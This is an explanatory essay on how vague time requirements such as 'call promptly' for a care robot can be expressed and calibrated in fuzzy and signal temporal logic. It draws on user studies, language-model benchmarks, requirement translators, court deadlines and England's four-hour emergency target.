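A sharp cutoff also appears when the robot has to act. Suppose it finds the woman while carrying a tray, and will drop the task only if finishing it first would lower the call's degree of promptness by more than 0.4. On the curve 60/(60 + t), a 40-second delay lowers it by exactly 0.4, so the robot finishes a task with 39 seconds left and abandons one with 41. This cutoff comes from the choice between two actions, so unlike a fixed deadline, it moves if the tray matters more or less.

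### Several tasks at once

When a robot has one response to make and must meet one minimum degree of promptness, that minimum is equivalent to a deadline. Degrees can be more useful when the robot has to choose between tasks that are all urgent to some extent.

Suppose another resident rings for a glass of water just as the robot finds the woman on the floor, and each task takes one instant. Either order satisfies both norms if both deadlines are at the third instant, and neither order does if both are at the first, so the deadlines give the robot no reason to call first in either case. Now let the degree for the call fall as before and the degree for the water fall by only 0.05 per instant. Calling first gives the call a degree of 1 and the water 0.95, while fetching the water first gives them 0.75 and 1. Calling first scores higher whether the designer compares the lower degrees (0.95 against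 0.75) or the sums (1.95 against 1.75).

Degrees would also give Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner a penalty for delay, which it lacks when the norm is G(fall → F call). A designer could multiply the norm's weight by the degree lost. With a weight of 200, the call at the third instant would incur a penalty of 100.

When two requirements conflict, Anggraini looks for the highest degree to which both can be satisfied together. She criticises RELAX because it records that one requirement affects another but does not account for this when relaxing them. Her method uses the mathematical relation between the two requirements.

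Suppose the telephone connection is down, so the robot must drive 30 metres to the nurses' station, past sleeping residents. Its quietness has degree 1 at 0.5 metres per second and falls evenly to 0 at 1.5 metres per second. Its promptness has degree 1 if it arrives in 20 seconds and falls evenly to 0 at 60 seconds. At 0.5 metres per second the trip takes 60 seconds, so its promptness is 0, and at 1.5 metres per second the trip takes 20 seconds, so its quietness is 0. At about 0.87 metres per second it arrives after about 35 seconds, and both degrees are 0.63. Any other speed lowers one of them. If full quietness and full promptness were both strict requirements, we could conclude only that the task was impossible.

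*Robot Tasks with Fuzzy Time Requirements from Natural Language Instructions* also uses gradual curves to schedule several tasks, but the curves come from people.

### Adding up a month of calls

Degrees are also useful for comparing records. Suppose that robots A and B each handle ten falls in a month. A calls at the third instant every time, while B calls at the first instant nine times and at the fourth instant once. With a deadline at the third instant, only B has broken the norm, but the average degree is 0.5 for A and 0.925 for B. Most people would probably prefer B, though the person who waited until the fourth instant might not.

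Fuzzy-time logic, however, combines the ten falls with "always" and has no averaging operator. "Always" applies the rule for "and" repeatedly, so the result depends on that rule.

| Method | Robot A | Robot B | Better robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline at the third instant | kept | broken | A |
| "Always", Zadeh or Gödel-Dummett | 0.5 | 0.25 | A |
| "Always", product | 0.001 | 0.25 | B |
| "Always", Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0.25 | B |
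| Average degree | 0.5 | 0.925 | B |

Under Zadeh's rules, a month's score depends only on the worst call. With the other two kinds of "and", every late call lowers the score, so a robot in a home with many falls may score worse than an equally quick robot in a home with few. Under Łukasiewicz's rules, four calls at the second instant are enough to bring the score to 0, the same as never calling. The rules that worked best for the repeated call are therefore a poor choice for scoring a whole month, and a designer may need to compute the average outside the logic.

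The nursing home could also skip fuzzy logic and average the delays themselves, which gives 90 seconds for A and 39 for B. Degrees of lateness improve on this only if harm does not grow evenly with time, or if the home wants to combine promptness with something it doesn't measure in seconds, such as quietness.

### Who chooses the penalties?

To set a fixed deadline, a designer chooses one number. To use the penalty function in the example, the designer must choose three intermediate degrees, the instant at which the function reaches 0, the length of an instant, and the rules for "or", "and" and "not". If nobody can say whether "promptly" means 60 seconds or 90, it is hard to see how anybody could know that a call at the third instant is prompt to degree 0.5 rather than 0.6.

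The published work gives little help with this. Frigeri and colleagues let a designer use a different penalty function for each operator in a formula, and they describe their choice of semantics as "arbitrary", though reasonable. In their electricity example, an appliance must be available almost always during the day, and they tolerate up to 20 minutes of poor availability with the function

η(n) = exp(−(n/20)²)

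They call this appropriate but don't explain the choice of 20 or the function's shape. The penalty function is 0 beyond 20 minutes, so it has a sharp cutoff of its own, dropping from 0.37 at the 20th bad minute to 0 at the 21st. Anggraini notes that the RELAX publication gave no practical way to calculate how far a system satisfies a requirement, and she supplies her own functions.

How much a poor choice of penalties matters depends on how the degrees are used. One designer might choose the penalties 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and another 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A call at the third instant gets 0.9 from the first and 0.2 from the second, but an earlier call scores higher than a later one under either choice, unless both come too late to count. If calling is the robot's only task, it calls at once under either choice. The exact values matter when the robot weighs the call against another task,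 somebody sets a minimum degree, or the home averages the degrees over a month of calls.

A small timing error by the designer can also matter less than it would with a fixed deadline. Shifting the original penalties by one instant changes a call's degree by at most 0.25, while shifting a deadline by one instant can change a call from kept to broken. This advantage disappears if she adds a minimum degree, because that creates a deadline, which moves when the penalties shift.

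The head nurse's judgements from the learning examples would not supply the missing degrees, because she only accepted or rejected each call. If she accepted six of ten calls at the third instant, the nursing home could calculate a rate of 0.6. That would be the probability that she accepts such a call, which is not obviously the same as how prompt the call is.

### Degrees and probabilities

Frigeri and colleagues explain the difference between probability and truth degree with two statements about electricity. "Tomorrow there will be a power outage" might have a probability of 3.8%. By the end of tomorrow, everybody will know whether an outage happened, and the probability will be 0 or 1. "Tomorrow the number of outages will be low" might have a truth degree of 0.038, meaning that the number will be high. Counting the outages will not turn this degree into 0 or 1, because the doubt is about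 where "low" ends.

Before the robot calls, the probability that it will call by the third instant may be 0.5. Once the log records a call at that instant, the probability is 1, but the degree of "soon call" is still 0.5. This argument for separating degree from probability assumes that "soon" has no hidden sharp boundary. On Williamson's account it has one that nobody knows, so the 0.5 could be the probability that the call fell within it.

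The journal version of *RELAX* gives a related reason for using fuzzy logic. A probability distribution could describe when the call is likely to happen, but not whether any of those times was early enough. The conference version blurs this distinction when it describes the fuzzy delay in "as early as possible" as "most likely to be zero". A robot with a bad connection may be most likely to call after three minutes, but a call with no delay would still satisfy "as early as possible" to the highest degree.

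Degrees of promptness are easy to confuse with probabilities because the product rule for "or", a + b − ab, also gives the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. If the robot's two calls had independent chances of 0.5 and 0.25 of reaching a nurse, the chance that at least one got through would be 0.625, so a second call would help. If 0.5 and 0.25 are instead degrees of promptness, the formula still gives 0.625, so the robot scores higher for calling late twice than for making either late call alone.

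A planner can combine probabilities with degrees. If the robot has a 0.8 probability of getting a line at the first instant and otherwise gets one at the third, the expected degree of "soon call" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. No actual call will have that degree, since a call at the first instant has degree 1 and a call at the third has degree 0.5.

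## How can people be asked how long is too long, and can a language model answer for them?

Fuzzy temporal logic needs a penalty for every instant of delay, and a designer made up the penalties in the examples so far. For *Robot Tasks with Fuzzy Time Requirements from Natural Language Instructions*, Sucker, Neubauer and Henrich (2024) instead had participants read instructions such as "The assignment should start in 30 minutes!" and use a mouse to draw a curve over a one-hour timeline. The curve is called a satisfaction function, and its height at each moment, from 0 to 1, shows how satisfied the participant would be if the task started then.

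### Curves for 14 instructions

Twelve of the 14 instructions combined "in", "after" or "before the next" with one minute, 10 minutes, 30 minutes or approximately 10 minutes. The other two asked for a start now and a start soon. Sucker and colleagues excluded one participant who had drawn no satisfaction around the time that an instruction named, which left 32. For each moment on the timeline, they took the median of the participants' satisfaction values, then looked for a simple shape that matched the median curve.

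For the "in" instructions, a trapezoid fitted better than the bell curve the researchers had expected. In a trapezoid, satisfaction rises in a straight line, stays level for a while, and falls in a straight line. Its error was 0.084 to 0.206, compared with 0.221 to 0.890 for the bell curve. For the "before" instructions, satisfaction was highest from the start of the timeline up to the stated time. A trapezoid fitted two of these four instructions best and a bell curve fitted the other two best, with errors from 0.008 to 0.098.

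A trapezoid was the best fit for all four "after" instructions, but it fitted less reliably, with errors from 0.038 to 0.774. Satisfaction rose about 19 times as fast as it fell, with average slopes of 5.946 on the early side and 0.312 on the late side. The researchers had expected satisfaction to stay at its maximum for the rest of the hour, but it fell even though "after 10 minutes" literally allows any later time. Participants seem to have understood the phrase as "after 10 minutes, and not too long after".

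Four numbers describe a trapezoid, one for each corner. A norm such as "call promptly" needs only two, because no call is too early. They are the longest delay that is still fully satisfactory and the shortest delay that is not satisfactory at all. If these were 60 and 180 seconds, the curve would match the earlier example in which the degree of promptness falls evenly between those times.

Tolerance also grew with the time stated. Sucker and colleagues treated each median curve as a probability distribution and calculated its variance, a measure of spread. The variance was 0.197 for "now" and 1.63 for "in 30 minutes", about eight times as large. Variance grows with the square of the width, so the curve for "in 30 minutes" was nearly three times as wide.

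Some of this growth occurs because nobody can start a task before being asked, so the curve for "now" has only a late side. Cutting a symmetric trapezoid down the middle reduces its variance to between a quarter and a third of the original, so roughly a two- or threefold increase remains that would be due to people's greater tolerance. The result still matters for the fall norm because "promptly" is much closer to "now" than to "in 30 minutes", and a designer who used the width of a curve for a distant appointment would give the robot too much time.

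### From curves to a schedule

If a robot has one task, it can start at the top of the curve. With several tasks, it may have to start some of them at a worse time. Sucker and colleagues choose the start times t₁ to tₙ that maximise the product

ψ₁(t₁) × ψ₂(t₂) × … × ψₙ(tₙ)

where ψ (psi) is the satisfaction function of each task. One robot does all the tasks, so each must end before the next begins.

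Suppose one resident wants the care robot to walk him to the television room in ten minutes, and another wants her room tidied in ten minutes. The walk takes 6 minutes and the tidying takes 8. Both residents are fully satisfied if the robot starts between minutes 9 and 11. Satisfaction falls evenly on either side of that window, reaching 0 at minutes 3 and 15 for the walk and at minutes 5 and 19 for the tidying.

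The best schedule starts the walk at minute 8 (satisfaction 0.83) and the tidying at minute 14 (satisfaction 0.63), for a product of 0.52. If the robot tidies first, the product never exceeds 0.06, because the first resident minds a late start far more than the second does. Two fixed windows from minute 9 to minute 11 would only show that the robot cannot satisfy both people.

Multiplying the two degrees gives a more balanced result than adding them. Adding them would start the walk at minute 9, which gives the walk's resident full satisfaction and the other resident only 0.5. A very low degree also makes the whole product low, as the researchers wanted for start times that are barely acceptable to somebody.

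This causes trouble when a value reaches 0. Suppose the telephone connection is down and the robot cannot call until the satisfaction function for the call has reached 0. The product is then 0 whatever the robot does, so it gains nothing by doing its other tasks on time. Sucker and colleagues suggest keeping every function above some small minimum. The robot then gains by doing its other tasks on time, but if the minimum is the same for every late call, it still gains nothing by calling after ten minutes instead of an hour.

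The product also weights all tasks equally. Delaying a call for help until satisfaction drops to 0.5 lowers it as much as delaying a glass of water to the same level. A designer would have to account for importance separately, for instance by counting the call's satisfaction several times in the product.

Checking every combination of start times quickly becomes impractical, since five tasks with 100 possible start times each have 10 billion combinations. The researchers therefore suggest approximate methods such as hill climbing, which shifts the start times step by step as long as the product improves. The user study tested the curves but not the schedules.

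### What the Bayreuth curves leave out

The 32 participants were mostly students and employees of the University of Bayreuth, and 29 had a German cultural background. Twenty-six were men, four were women and two did not answer. All were between 21 and 35, so the sample probably included no nursing home residents.

No robot took part, so participants only imagined waiting. They also did not know what the task was, so they had no harm to consider. Sucker and colleagues deliberately wrote only "the assignment" because they hoped for general results, although they assume that the application strongly affects satisfaction.

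The scenario may also have made people more lenient, because it described the robot or person as too busy with other assignments to keep exactly to the stated times. That leniency would tend to widen the curves.

"Soon" was one of the 14 instructions, chosen to represent "approximately now", but the researchers report no separate result for it. They leave instructions without an explicit time to future work. Their proposed system could handle "soon" with rules about the situation, such as the temperature of a pan. For an instruction that contains a number, it could shift a stored curve to the stated time. They have not yet tested how well a robot could construct the right curve this way.

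### One delay at a time

Drawing gives a lot of information quickly, since each curve contains 800 values. Researchers can instead show people one delay at a time and ask for a rating, as in the Kenneweg survey of "just" and "recently". With seven delays for each of 14 instructions, every participant would have had to answer 98 questions. Sucker and colleagues chose drawing because they could not have collected enough ratings that way.

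A single delay is easier to judge, however, and closer to real life. A nurse can say whether 70 seconds was too long without imagining every other delay. The comparison between robots and people suggests that the two formats also give different answers.

Half of the participants read that a robot would do the task, and half that a person would. The researchers predicted that participants would be more lenient towards the person, because they would expect a robot to be precise. But the median curve was wider for the robot in 12 of the 14 instructions.

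The study ended with one case, a task that should have started at ten minutes and was three minutes late. The robot's most common rating was the lowest on the scale, and the person's was the middle one. This time the difference was in the predicted direction, but not statistically significant (p = 0.267). If it made no difference who did the task, about 27% of such studies would still show a gap at least this large by chance. Sixteen people in each group may also have been too few to detect a real difference.

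The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether people judge a late robot harshly or only draw narrower curves for people. A nursing home could use both formats with the same person. She would draw her curve for calls after a fall, and the interviewer would then describe a call with a delay near the edge of that curve and ask whether she would complain. If she would complain about a call she rated as good on her curve, the home should not base a time bound on the curve alone.

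### Choosing between two behaviours

People can also compare two behaviours without scoring either. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, showed people pairs of simulated drives and asked which they preferred. The car approached a stop sign in one scenario and a crossing with a pedestrian on it in the other. Eight people aged 25 to 35 took part in each scenario and judged 50 pairs. Every drive obeyed the traffic rule, which the researchers had written in STL.

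The method uses a weighted version of STL. In ordinary STL, robustness is positive if a recording satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For "eventually", robustness is the best value in the time window, and for "always", the worst. Weighted STL multiplies the value at each time step by a positive weight before choosing the best or worst. The program looks for weights that give the preferred drive a higher score than the other one in as many pairs as possible. At the stop sign, trying 1,000 random sets of weights worked about as well as a slower method that adjusts them gradually.

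For each person, the researchers repeatedly fitted the weights to 35 pairs and predicted the other 15 choices. The predictions were right 77.0% of the time for the stop sign and 91.4% for the pedestrian crossing. Two standard methods of learning preferences reached 75.7% and 76.7% for the stop sign, and 88.4% and 88.7% for the crossing. These differences are small for a pilot study of eight people.

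The larger advantage of weighted STL is a safety guarantee. No choice of weights can make a drive that breaks the rule score higher than one that satisfies it, because a positive weight cannot turn a negative number into a positive one. Karagulle and colleagues tested this on one participant's data by pairing rule-breaking drives with rule-following ones. After training only on drives that followed the rule, the standard methods scored the rule-following drive higher in just 40% and 31% of cases, while weighted STL did so every time. Adding rule-breaking drives to the training data raised the standard methods to 87% and 100%, but they still had no guarantee for other cases.

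These weights rank calls within a time window whose length the designer has already set. Suppose the fall norm has a τ of 180 seconds, and calls after 0, 60, 120 and 180 seconds have the weights 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. An earlier call then scores higher, much as it does with a penalty function, but a call after 181 seconds still breaks the norm whatever the weights are. Since every weight must be above 0, the program can learn to make calls in the last minute count for almost nothing, but it cannot shorten the window.

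The weights also have no absolute meaning. Karagulle and colleagues prove that multiplying all the outermost weights in a formula by the same positive number does not change the predicted preferences. A weight of 0.8 therefore does not mean that a person is 80% satisfied, or that 80% of people would accept the call.

Applying the method to a telephone call would also raise a technical problem. The researchers give a yes-or-no fact a robustness of plus or minus infinity, and infinity multiplied by any weight is still infinity, so every call inside the window would score the same. The designer would have to represent the call with finite numbers, such as 1 for calling and −1 for not calling.

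As with the head nurse's ranking of calls, the program would learn little from comparisons of delay alone. Pairs are more informative when calling sooner means neglecting something else. A nurse could compare a robot that calls after 30 seconds but leaves another resident half out of her chair with one that seats the resident first and calls after 90 seconds. The nurse's choice shows whether she would accept an extra minute's delay for the sake of the other resident.

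The safety guarantee can work against the nurse if the rule it protects is badly set. If seating the resident took so long that the call came after 200 seconds, the careful robot would break a 180-second bound, and weighted STL would rank it below the careless one, whatever the nurse chose.

People can answer only a limited number of questions in this format too. Karagulle and colleagues found that even 50 pairs could be overwhelming. They asked the stop-sign questions twice to see whether people gave the same answers, and predictions were worse for participants who were less consistent.

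### Ten people with ten sharp limits

However the question is asked, a robot that serves many people needs a way to combine their answers. Suppose the robot has promised to come back soon, and ten residents each have a limit on how long it may take. The limits are 1 minute, 2 minutes, and so on up to 10. Each resident is fully satisfied up to and including her limit, and not satisfied at all after it.

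| Delay | Residents still satisfied | Mean satisfaction | Median satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 6 minutes | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 minutes | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The mean falls in small steps. With a thousand residents whose limits were spread evenly over the ten minutes, it would look like a smooth slope. Ten residents who each drew a straight line from 1 at the start to 0 at ten minutes would produce almost the same slope. So a graded curve for a group is no evidence that any one person's judgement is graded.

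The mean ratings of "just" had the same ambiguity, and here it affects what the robot should learn. If each resident has a sharp limit, the robot could do much better by learning each person's limit. If each resident's satisfaction declines gradually, everyone is moderately dissatisfied at six minutes, and learning about individuals would not help.

If everyone draws only 0 or 1, the median at any moment, unlike the mean, can only be 0, 1 or, in a tie, 0.5. The Bayreuth trapezoids are median curves, so sharp individual limits alone cannot produce their sloping sides. Where a median curve has a value other than 0, 0.5 or 1, such as 0.7, at least one of the two middle participants must have drawn a value between 0 and 1. This is weak evidence of graded judgement, because drawing a curve encourages slopes just as a rating scale encourages graded answers.

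Sucker and colleagues preferred the median to the mean because a few extreme answers hardly affect it. For a norm about harm, this is also a weakness. In the group with sharp limits, a robot that returned after five and a half minutes would be at the edge of the median curve, but half of the ten residents would already be dissatisfied. A bound of 2 minutes would satisfy nine of them. A bound that nearly everyone accepts protects the impatient minority, but a single unreasonable answer can make it very strict.

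A median can also hide a disagreement between groups. If six residents allow 20 minutes and four allow 2, the median curve stays at 1 until minute 20, even though four people wanted the robot back by minute 2. Sucker and colleagues suggest dividing users into subgroups when their answers differ widely, as the answers to some of the "after" instructions did. Each subgroup then needs enough people. The study's two groups of 16 were too small to settle whether people treat robots and humans differently.

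Setting a separate time bound for each person avoids averaging across people. Karagulle and colleagues fit different weights for each participant, and a nursing home could do something similar for long-term residents. But Sucker and colleagues point out that user profiles do not help where users change often or are unknown in advance, as with a visitor who falls in the lobby.

A personal bound can also be unfair in a way that a shared bound is not. A resident who hates to be a nuisance might say that she doesn't mind lying on the floor for ten minutes. If the robot followed such answers, the least demanding people would get the slowest help. Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm includes what a community demands, and the community may demand a quick call for someone who would not demand it herself.

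A person may be dissatisfied with a call after 40 seconds and still think that the robot kept the norm, so questions about satisfaction can't establish a norm's time bound. An interviewer would have to ask when the robot has done something wrong, or when others would be entitled to complain. Neither the Bayreuth study nor the driving study included such a question.

### Whose answer should count

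A robot's users are the obvious people to ask, but its timing affects others too. Karagulle and colleagues learned how people like an autonomous car to approach a crossing, but did not ask pedestrians what they would prefer. Pedestrians' interests entered only through the traffic rule, which limits what a user's preferences can change.

A woman who has fallen knows best how frightening the wait for help is, but she may be unconscious, or not know that she is bleeding internally. Other residents can say how much noise they will tolerate at night, which matters if the robot sounds an alarm. Nurses and doctors can better judge how the danger grows with time, but they also answer the calls, so how often they want to be interrupted could influence their estimates.

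These people need different questions. A designer could ask the clinician after how many seconds a delay becomes dangerous, and use the answer as a fixed limit. Residents and their families could then say which behaviour they prefer within that limit. This resembles the division in weighted STL, where the formula sets the rule and the weights rank the behaviours that follow it. The fixed limit also stops a majority who don't mind waiting from voting for a dangerous delay.

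The stakeholder workshops behind SLEEC rules already bring together users, carers and other experts, so they would be a natural place to ask such questions.

### How models handle "just" and "a long time ago"

A designer could save time by asking a language model, instead of surveying people, how many seconds "promptly" allows. *TRAVELER* tests a related ability by giving a model a list of 5 to 100 dated household events and asking questions about them. A third of the 3,300 questions contain an explicit date, a third contain an expression such as "yesterday", and a third contain "just", "recently", "some time ago" or "long time ago".

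Vague questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers ran seven new surveys with 50 native speakers each. They used the median rating as the probability that a time expression applies to an event a given time after it happened. In one example, Tom ate risotto in the kitchen two hours ago and a week ago. "A long time ago" has a probability of 0 for the recent meal and 0.75 for the earlier one. A model asked whether Tom ate risotto there a long time ago scores 0.75 for answering "yes" and 0.25 for answering "no".

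The best possible score on this question is therefore 75%. If the probability is 0.5, a model scores 50% whatever it answers.

The four models averaged 84% on explicit dates, 58% on expressions such as "yesterday", and 39% on the vague questions. On the vague questions, Gemma 7B scored 26%, Llama 3 70B 41%, GPT-4 42% and Llama 3 8B 45%. The paper attributes the 45% to the larger Llama model in one sentence, but to the smaller one in the table and the discussion. The gap between 84% and 39% overstates how much harder the vague questions are, because even a perfect model would score less than 100% on them.

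The test set-up may have lowered the scores further. The researchers chose their prompt based on its results on the dated and "yesterday" questions. It instructed the model to look for events whose date matched the question, which does not suit "recently". The models also did worse on long lists. GPT-4's accuracy on vague questions fell by 34 percentage points between lists of 5 and lists of 100 events, so part of the problem was keeping track of the events rather than understanding the words.

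All four models date from early 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. The scoring method is still useful because it compares a model with a spread of human opinion. But the ratings describe past meals and films, so even a model that reproduced them perfectly might still be wrong about how soon a robot must call for help after a fall.

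### When the sentence gives no number

Language models already supply time bounds when people use them to translate English requirements into temporal logic. Suppose a nurse types, "If you find a resident on the floor, call for help promptly." A program that translates this into STL needs a value for the time bound τ.

When a requirement gives no time bound, a language model translating it into a formula may make up a number. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, warn that the formula may then reflect the translator's assumptions instead of anything the person wrote. They tested seven language models on 500 requirements from driving, warehouse vehicles, drones and smart homes. In 43 of them, experts had marked information such as a threshold or a time bound as missing. The best models translated about 89% of the 500 correctly at the first attempt. Ye and Yin argue that better translation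 alone cannot remove the remaining errors, since no translator can recover information that nobody wrote down.

A made-up bound is hard to notice because the formula G(fall → F[0,60] call) looks the same whether the 60 came from a fall protocol or from the model.

Other programs leave the bound out. FRET, a NASA requirements tool, accepts structured English with a field for timing. According to *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), the field has ten options, including "immediately" and "within N time units", and an empty field means "eventually". *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) uses FRET for a robot that helps people dress. One safety requirement is that the robot stop immediately if it loses track of the user. Four other requirements have no timing, so FRET only requires that the response happen eventually. This default is at least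 predictable, so an engineer who knows it can fill in the field.

LTL cannot express a number of seconds. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes an LTL translator that translated 88.4% of 112 spacecraft requirements correctly. The paper left out requirements such as "response within 5 seconds" for this reason. In such a system, "promptly" would have to become "eventually", which sets no time bound, or some number of steps, which would be another made-up number.

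A program can also ask the user. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, trained a language model to recognise requirements with missing information, including vague time words such as "soon", "later" and "in a moment". When it finds one, another model writes a question for the user, adds the answer to the requirement, and checks it again. On a test set, the detector was right in 91.1% of cases, compared with 50.8% to 67.6% for five general-purpose models and 79.3% for three computer science students with basic training. The general-purpose models were from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

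Fang and colleagues made most of the detector's training examples by having GPT-4o delete details from complete requirements or replace them with loose phrases, for instance changing an explicit interval to "within the next period of time". Every vague sentence therefore had an exact original, as when a nurse says "promptly" but has the two-minute protocol in mind. If she never had a number in mind, the program will keep asking her until the requirement looks complete, so she has to choose a number to end the questions.

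The ten people who answered the questions in the main test were also unusual, since all were graduate students or researchers with at least three years' experience of STL. When different participants clarified the same requirement, the resulting formulas matched in 87.2% of comparisons. Nurses asked how many seconds "promptly" allows would probably agree much less often.

Even if the user is asked for a time bound before translation, the resulting formula can still measure it from the wrong moment. In one worked example, the user explains that a 30-second period begins when a signal first exceeds 0.2, but the formula printed in the paper starts the period at the beginning of the recording. The same mistake in the fall norm would require a call within a minute of the start of the shift.

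Ye and Yin's method could catch such errors, because the user checks the result. One program writes the formula and another translates it back into English, for example as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user, who doesn't need to read STL, either accepts this or says what is wrong, and the first program revises the formula. With this loop, the four strongest models reached between 98.0% and 99.2% on the 500 requirements. Telling a model only that it was wrong gave much smaller gains, which makes sense for a missing bound, because the model can only guess again.

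In that experiment, a language model played the user. Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real people, who accepted a formula in 202 of them. Most failures involved the smallest translation models. For the best model, people accepted all 40 formulas, with an average of 0.3 corrections each.

A nurse's acceptance of a formula is weaker evidence for its time bound than for the rest of it. She can see that "at some point" is wrong if she meant "the whole time". But if the screen shows that the robot will call within 60 seconds, she may accept that because it sounds reasonable, and she might have accepted 120 seconds just as readily. A designer could test this by showing different nurses different numbers and comparing how many accept each one.

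Finally, a translator could leave τ open and return the template G(fall → F[0,τ] call). A short search found no language-model translator that does this for English sentences, although Video2STL, which learns from recordings of tasks, already writes templates without numbers. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a review, treats translating language and learning from examples as two separate ways to write a specification. Combining them looks technically easy, since Fang and colleagues already turn finished formulas into templates, with symbols in place of the time bounds, to score them. A translator that stopped at the template would show the nursing home which number was missing, and the home could then get it from calls its nurses had judged or from the people who live and work there.

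## Do fixed deadlines distort the norms they stand for?

Suppose the nursing home adopts the 4-minute limit from ALMI's fall rule, so that its norm becomes G(fall → F[0,240] call), with time in seconds. Someone who preferred the original word "promptly" could make four complaints:

- The limit has a sharp edge, so calls after 3:59 and 4:01 get opposite verdicts.
- The limit permits waiting, since a call after 3:59 counts as much as one after 0:10.
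- The limit ignores circumstances, such as how badly the person is hurt and whether the robot is free.
- "Promptly" may not describe a duration at all. It may mean "without needless delay", in which case the norm is about the robot's reasons for delaying, and no number of seconds expresses a reason.

Courts and governments have put hours on "promptly" and similar phrases for decades, and their critics have made the same complaints.

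### What happens when the limit passes

American police may arrest somebody without a warrant if they have probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a prudent person to believe that the suspect committed an offence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) concerned people in Florida who could spend 30 days or more in custody before a judge checked whether the police had such facts. The Court ruled that a judge must check either before the arrest or promptly after it. It gave a reason for this requirement but did not set a number of hours or days for "promptly". The police may hold a suspect briefly while they complete the administrative steps of the arrest. Once he is in custody, he can no longer escape or commit further crimes while they consult a judge, so the reasons for acting without one "evaporate".

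Lower courts then disagreed about how soon a "prompt" probable cause hearing had to be, and the U.S. Supreme Court set a limit in *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991). Riverside County in California checked probable cause at the arraignment, an early hearing on the charges, which it held within two days of arrest, not counting weekends and holidays. Somebody arrested late in the week could therefore wait five days, or seven over Thanksgiving. The Court ruled five to four that a county may combine the probable cause hearing with the arraignment but must hold them "as soon as is reasonably feasible, but in no event later than 48 hours" after the arrest.

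The 48-hour limit works differently from τ in the fall norm, because it mainly determines who has the burden of proof. A prisoner who gets a hearing within 48 hours can still win his case if he proves that the delay was unreasonable. The Court's examples of unreasonable delay are delay to gather evidence that would justify the arrest, delay out of ill will, and "delay for delay's sake". After 48 hours, the government has to prove that an emergency or other extraordinary circumstance caused the delay, and neither a weekend nor the wish to combine hearings qualifies. A court could therefore excuse a hearing held after 49 hours and condemn one held after 47.

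European data protection law has a similar arrangement for personal data breaches. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which AuditFront's *GDPR Art.33* reproduces, requires an organisation to notify its supervisory authority "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of a breach. If the organisation takes longer, it must include reasons for the delay with the notice.

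The fall formula is harsher than either law. If the robot hasn't called after 4 minutes, G(fall → F[0,240] call) is false for the whole night whatever the robot does next, so a robot that plans only to satisfy this formula no longer has a reason to call. In Riverside County, the prisoner is still entitled to a hearing after 48 hours, and the GDPR still requires the late notice. A designer can preserve the duty to call after the limit by adding the norm G(fall → F call), which has no deadline, or by using an "otherwise" clause in SLEEC. The complaint about sharp edges therefore applies more to what the formula does after the limit than to the choice of a number.

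### The four-hour target

Since 2004, English hospitals have had to move nearly all patients out of the emergency department within four hours of arrival, by admitting them to a ward, transferring them or sending them home. The government first set the required share at 98% and lowered it to 95% in 2010. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that in 2011/12, a hospital that missed the 95% target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, while it earned $140 on average for treating a patient. Managers could lose their jobs, and many departments had computer systems that alerted doctors when a patient approached the limit.

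Gruber and colleagues analysed 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving spiked sharply just before four hours. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, a summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, reports that more than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the limit.

The researchers could not compare hospitals with and without the target, because it applied throughout England, and no systematic data on waits existed from before 2004. Instead, they sorted the visits into ten-minute groups by length and fitted a smooth curve to the groups below 180 minutes and above 400 minutes. They used the curve to estimate how many patients would have left at each time between those points without the target. This assumes that the target did not change waits outside that window.

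The target shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for patients within the window and 59 minutes for those whose waits staff brought under the limit.

Deaths were harder to analyse because the target changed which patients left just before four hours. If staff hurry some patients who would otherwise have stayed five hours, the death rate in that group changes simply because it contains different people. Gruber and colleagues calculated the size of this change and attributed the remaining difference to the target. They estimated that the target reduced deaths within 30 days by 14%, or about 0.4 percentage points, and deaths within a year by 3.1%.

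The limit also distorted medical decisions. Admissions rose by 12% relative to the expected rate, but the extra admissions led to no significant increase in procedures or days in hospital. The researchers conclude that many of these admissions were placeholders that let the hospital meet the target. Total costs rose by about 5%. When patients were about to exceed four hours, doctors also focused on them, and new arrivals who could expect to stay between three and four hours waited longer.

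Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have prevented the deaths. To separate them, Gruber and colleagues compared 36 groups of diagnoses. Waits and deaths both fell most for the most severe diagnoses, but admissions rose no more for these than for others. On days when wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, but the effect on deaths was about the same. Both comparisons suggest that the shorter waits helped prevent the deaths. On the economics site VoxEU, the researchers call the evidence for this strong but "not causal".

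The estimate for deaths also relies on the assumption that staff did not select which patients to hurry. The hurried patients were similar to the others in age and in how often they had arrived by ambulance, but they were slightly more likely to be women and had slightly worse medical histories. Patients with worse histories are more likely to die, so this difference would make the target look less beneficial than it was. The journal version, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), reports the same 21 minutes and 14%.

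The study compares having a sharp limit with having no incentive at the limit, while holding staff and equipment constant, so it is good evidence that a crude limit can help people even while it distorts decisions. It doesn't show that a sharp limit works better than a fine that grows with every extra 15 minutes.

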